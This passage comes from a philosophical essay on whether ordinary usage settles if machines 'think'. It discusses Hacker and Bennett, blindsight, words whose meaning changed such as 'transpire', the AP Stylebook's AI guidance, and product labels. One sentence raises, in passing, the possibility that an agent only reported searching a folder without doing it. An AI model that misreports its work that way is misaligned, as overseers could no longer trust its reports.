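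Hansen also reports a dilemma Jackman raised for defences like Hacker's. A speaker may not need to consult anyone to know the rules she herself follows, but she can't infer that other people follow them too. If she means the rules everyone shares, she may have learned them wrongly, like someone who thinks "arthritis" covers a pain in the thigh.

Stanley Cavell, who debated with Mates in 1957, suggested that a statement about what "we" do can lay down a rule, and Hansen thinks this suggestion is worth keeping. A mother who says "We send thank-you cards in this family" is laying down a rule, so the fact that nobody sent any last year doesn't refute her. A rebellious son should object that the rule isn't hers to make. "We don't say that machines think" could also lay down a rule, and then no survey could refute it. Any speaker of the language may propose such a rule, but the proposal succeeds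 only if others adopt it, and anyone else may propose the opposite. This reading would protect Hacker from surveys, but he can't easily accept it, because he insists that describing grammar is not legislating.

### When competent speakers disagree

Machiel Keestra, a philosopher in Amsterdam, and Stephen Cowley, who works on language and psychology, doubt that there is one set of rules to describe. In *Foundationalism and neuroscience* (2009), they object to Bennett and Hacker's idea that a word means what "the community of speakers" accepts as a correct explanation of it. Keestra and Cowley want scientists to be free to adjust concepts gradually as evidence comes in. In *Concepts* (2011), they add that competent speakers disagree about psychological words such as "conscious", as in arguments over abortion, euthanasia and animal rights, where people differ about what consciousness is as well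 as about ethics.

Hacker and Bennett answered that "we all know how to use the word", and that clarifying the concept requires nothing more. They compared such concepts to that of a vixen, which is simply a female fox. They are right about ordinary cases. People on both sides of the abortion debate agree that a boxer who has just been knocked out isn't conscious and that the referee counting over him is. They disagree about cases far from these, and machines are such a case. The knowledge that all competent speakers share is therefore least helpful in disputes like the one about machines.

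Hacker could also reply that people who think computers calculate don't understand the word. He already says that anyone who rejects his reminders about grammar shows incomprehension, not a different opinion. This is fair if someone denies that vixens are female. But if he said it of everyone who thinks that computers calculate, he would be counting people as competent only when they agreed with him, and the appeal to competent speakers would prove nothing. In *The Proper Province of Philosophy*, Sytsma (2009) argues that philosophers who reject empirical evidence have no way to resolve a dispute between people who both seem competent. He ran three studies on whether people apply "calculates" to computers, and according to Keestra and Cowley, many do. That doesn't settle the dispute, since Bennett and Hacker already accept that people talk this way and call it a manner of speaking. A better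 study would test whether people take back the claim that computers calculate when questioned about it.

Keestra and Cowley's best example is blindsight. Some patients with damage to the part of the brain that first receives signals from the eyes say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can make good guesses about what is there. Bennett and Hacker conclude that, because the usual signs of sight conflict, one can say neither that the patient sees the object nor that he doesn't. Keestra and Cowley would keep using the word "sight", because the conflict shows scientists what to investigate. The agent that searched for the March figures also meets some of the usual criteria for thinking and not others. If we follow Bennett and Hacker's treatment of blindsight, perhaps we should say neither that it thinks the file is missing nor that it doesn't. That conclusion is weaker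 than "computers cannot think", because it might no longer hold if a later machine met the remaining criteria.

### When a mistake becomes a rule

English speakers once said that news "transpired" when it leaked out. But a reader of "It transpired that the minister had resigned" could easily think "transpired" meant "happened", and by the late eighteenth century some people were using it that way. Nineteenth-century critics condemned this as a blunder. Today few people object, and someone who says that a wedding transpired on Tuesday, meaning that word of it got out that day, will mislead almost everyone.

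Using "transpire" for "happen" went from a mistake to a rule because people changed how they responded to it, not because a particular number of speakers adopted it. At first, someone who used the word this way would probably have accepted correction. Later, some people accepted correction and others defended the new use, so whether it was a mistake depended on which group one asked. Eventually, it was unusual to correct people for it. A researcher who counted only how often people used the word in each sense would have missed most of these changes.

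A mistake in arithmetic is different. Even if nine people in ten said that 7 × 8 is 54, they would be wrong, and they would admit it after laying out seven rows of eight coins. They accept a way of checking that doesn't depend on how many people give each answer. People who say "transpire" can check only what other speakers do. So a common mistake remains a mistake if speakers recognise a standard other than usage, such as a calculation, a rulebook or a sample of gold. Without such a standard, it remains a mistake only as long as enough people go on correcting it.

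The dispute about machines is partly about whether "think" has a further standard of this sort. On the facts-first view, it does. Hacker rejects that view, so his account depends on people continuing to correct one another. "The agent thinks the file is missing" seems to be in the middle stage now.

### Who might have the authority

"Think" is an everyday word, so the general public has a strong claim to decide how to use it. But the public is divided, and most people know little about how an agent works, while AI researchers know much more. Hacker doesn't give everyday language priority over technical language, so he can let researchers decide what a "thinking budget" is. They can also determine whether an agent searched a folder or only reported that it had. But knowing how a machine works doesn't make someone an authority on what counts as thinking, any more than knowing how a car works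 makes someone an authority on what counts as reckless driving.

Philosophers are practised at noticing differences such as the one between a mistake and an accident, so there is reason to listen to them. But the go-cart experiment is a reason not to rely on their claims about what everyone would say.

Institutions can issue instructions about language that some people have to follow. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, publishes a stylebook that many journalists use. In August 2023 it added guidance on artificial intelligence, which Meir announced in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. AP told journalists to avoid language that attributes human characteristics to these systems, and not to call them "he" or "she". According to AP's *AI* entries, this is because the systems "do not have thoughts or feelings" but can give the impression that they do.

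AP's reason is factual. It tells journalists that "the chatbot thinks" would mislead readers because it is false, not that a rule makes the sentence nonsense. The guidance therefore isn't independent evidence that machines don't think, since its editors started from that belief. If they changed their minds about the facts, they would have a reason to change the guidance. Garance Burke, an AP journalist, told the Reuters Institute that AP prepares such guidance by consulting experts inside and outside the agency and circulating drafts for comment, so the guidance's authority depends partly on the authority of those experts.

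AP also follows other people's usage. According to Masthead, the 2026 edition of the stylebook turns some two-word terms, such as "health care", into single words to reflect popular usage. The same edition adds an entry on AI agents. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, summarises the entry as describing systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. Almost the same description would fit a solicitor. AP's editors may want to keep human characteristics out of news about AI, but they have to describe agents in terms readers understand, and many of those terms are also used to describe people.

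Authorities sometimes make mistakes that later become rules. The word "internecine" used to mean "murderous". Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 defined it as involving mutual destruction, apparently because he took the Latin *inter* to mean "between". Because other speakers followed him, his definition is now roughly what most people understand by the word.

### Other languages

None of these authorities speaks for more than one language. Keestra and Cowley cite research suggesting that psychological concepts, and the behaviour people take as a sign of mental states, vary between cultures. Because that research is about human beings, it doesn't show how talk about machines differs between cultures, though it gives a reason to expect differences.

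In English, Maria can think for a minute and also think that the file is missing. A German speaker would usually say *nachdenken* for the first, and could say *glauben* or *meinen*, which are closer to "believe", for the second. German speakers might therefore come to apply one of these verbs to machines and not the others. Wittgenstein wrote the *Investigations* in German, and he used *denken* when he remarked that we say only of human beings and what is like them that they think. A survey of English speakers is at best indirect evidence about the rule he was describing.

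### When companies supply the words

Companies label their products with mental words, sometimes using a word in two senses, and their customers repeat them. Someone who writes "I switched on thinking and it thought for two minutes" may be doing little more than repeating the label on a button. If a researcher counts her sentence as evidence that the public believes machines think, and the company then cites that research to defend the label, the company is citing its own choice of words.

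How much it matters who started a usage depends on what the usage is evidence for. People who want to know the present rule needn't care. "Escalator" began as a trademark and is now the English word for a moving staircase. But anyone who treats ordinary talk as evidence of what machines are like should care a great deal, because ten newspapers that reprint the same press release provide only one piece of testimony. Researchers could look for the effect of labels by comparing verbs that appear on products with verbs that don't. If people said "thinks" far more often of models with a "thinking" setting than of similar models without one, but were equally ready to say "suspects" or "assumes" of both, the label would probably explain most of the difference.

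There is also pressure not to describe machines as agents. Tech Policy Press's *Choosing Our Words Carefully* describes principles that Tucker, a research director, set for her centre's writing. She wanted staff to name the companies responsible for a technology and to attribute agency to the people who build and use it, never to the technology itself. This may well make their writing clearer about who is to blame. But if many publications adopt such rules, the rarity of sentences like "the AI decided" will be evidence of editorial policy, and only weak evidence of what readers find natural to say.

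### What each position needs from the evidence

People who hold the present-usage view can accept that millions of people say computers think, but they need evidence that those people generally take it back when asked whether they mean it. They also need a test of competence with the word that speakers can pass while disagreeing with them. A good test might be whether a speaker applies "think" to human beings without difficulty. If people who pass keep insisting that an agent thinks, and can explain why, the claim that present rules exclude this use is hard to defend.

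The changing-grammar view needs evidence from more than one date, and some of the questions should be about old, unaltered machines. Researchers would also have to record what people do with machines, since a change in speech alone might only reflect fashion.

On the facts-first view, usage matters mainly for finding out which state people have been talking about. The most useful speakers are those who have watched a machine at work and haven't taken their words from its marketing.

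Those who hold the decision view need to know what people use the word for. Livengood and Sytsma recommend "experimental explication", in which researchers study what people use an old term for and then how closely a proposed replacement resembles it. For "think", researchers might ask what a nurse, a judge and an office manager each infer when somebody uses the word. If the three infer different things, the researchers would know who would lose a word they need under each definition, though a poll would not show which definition to adopt.
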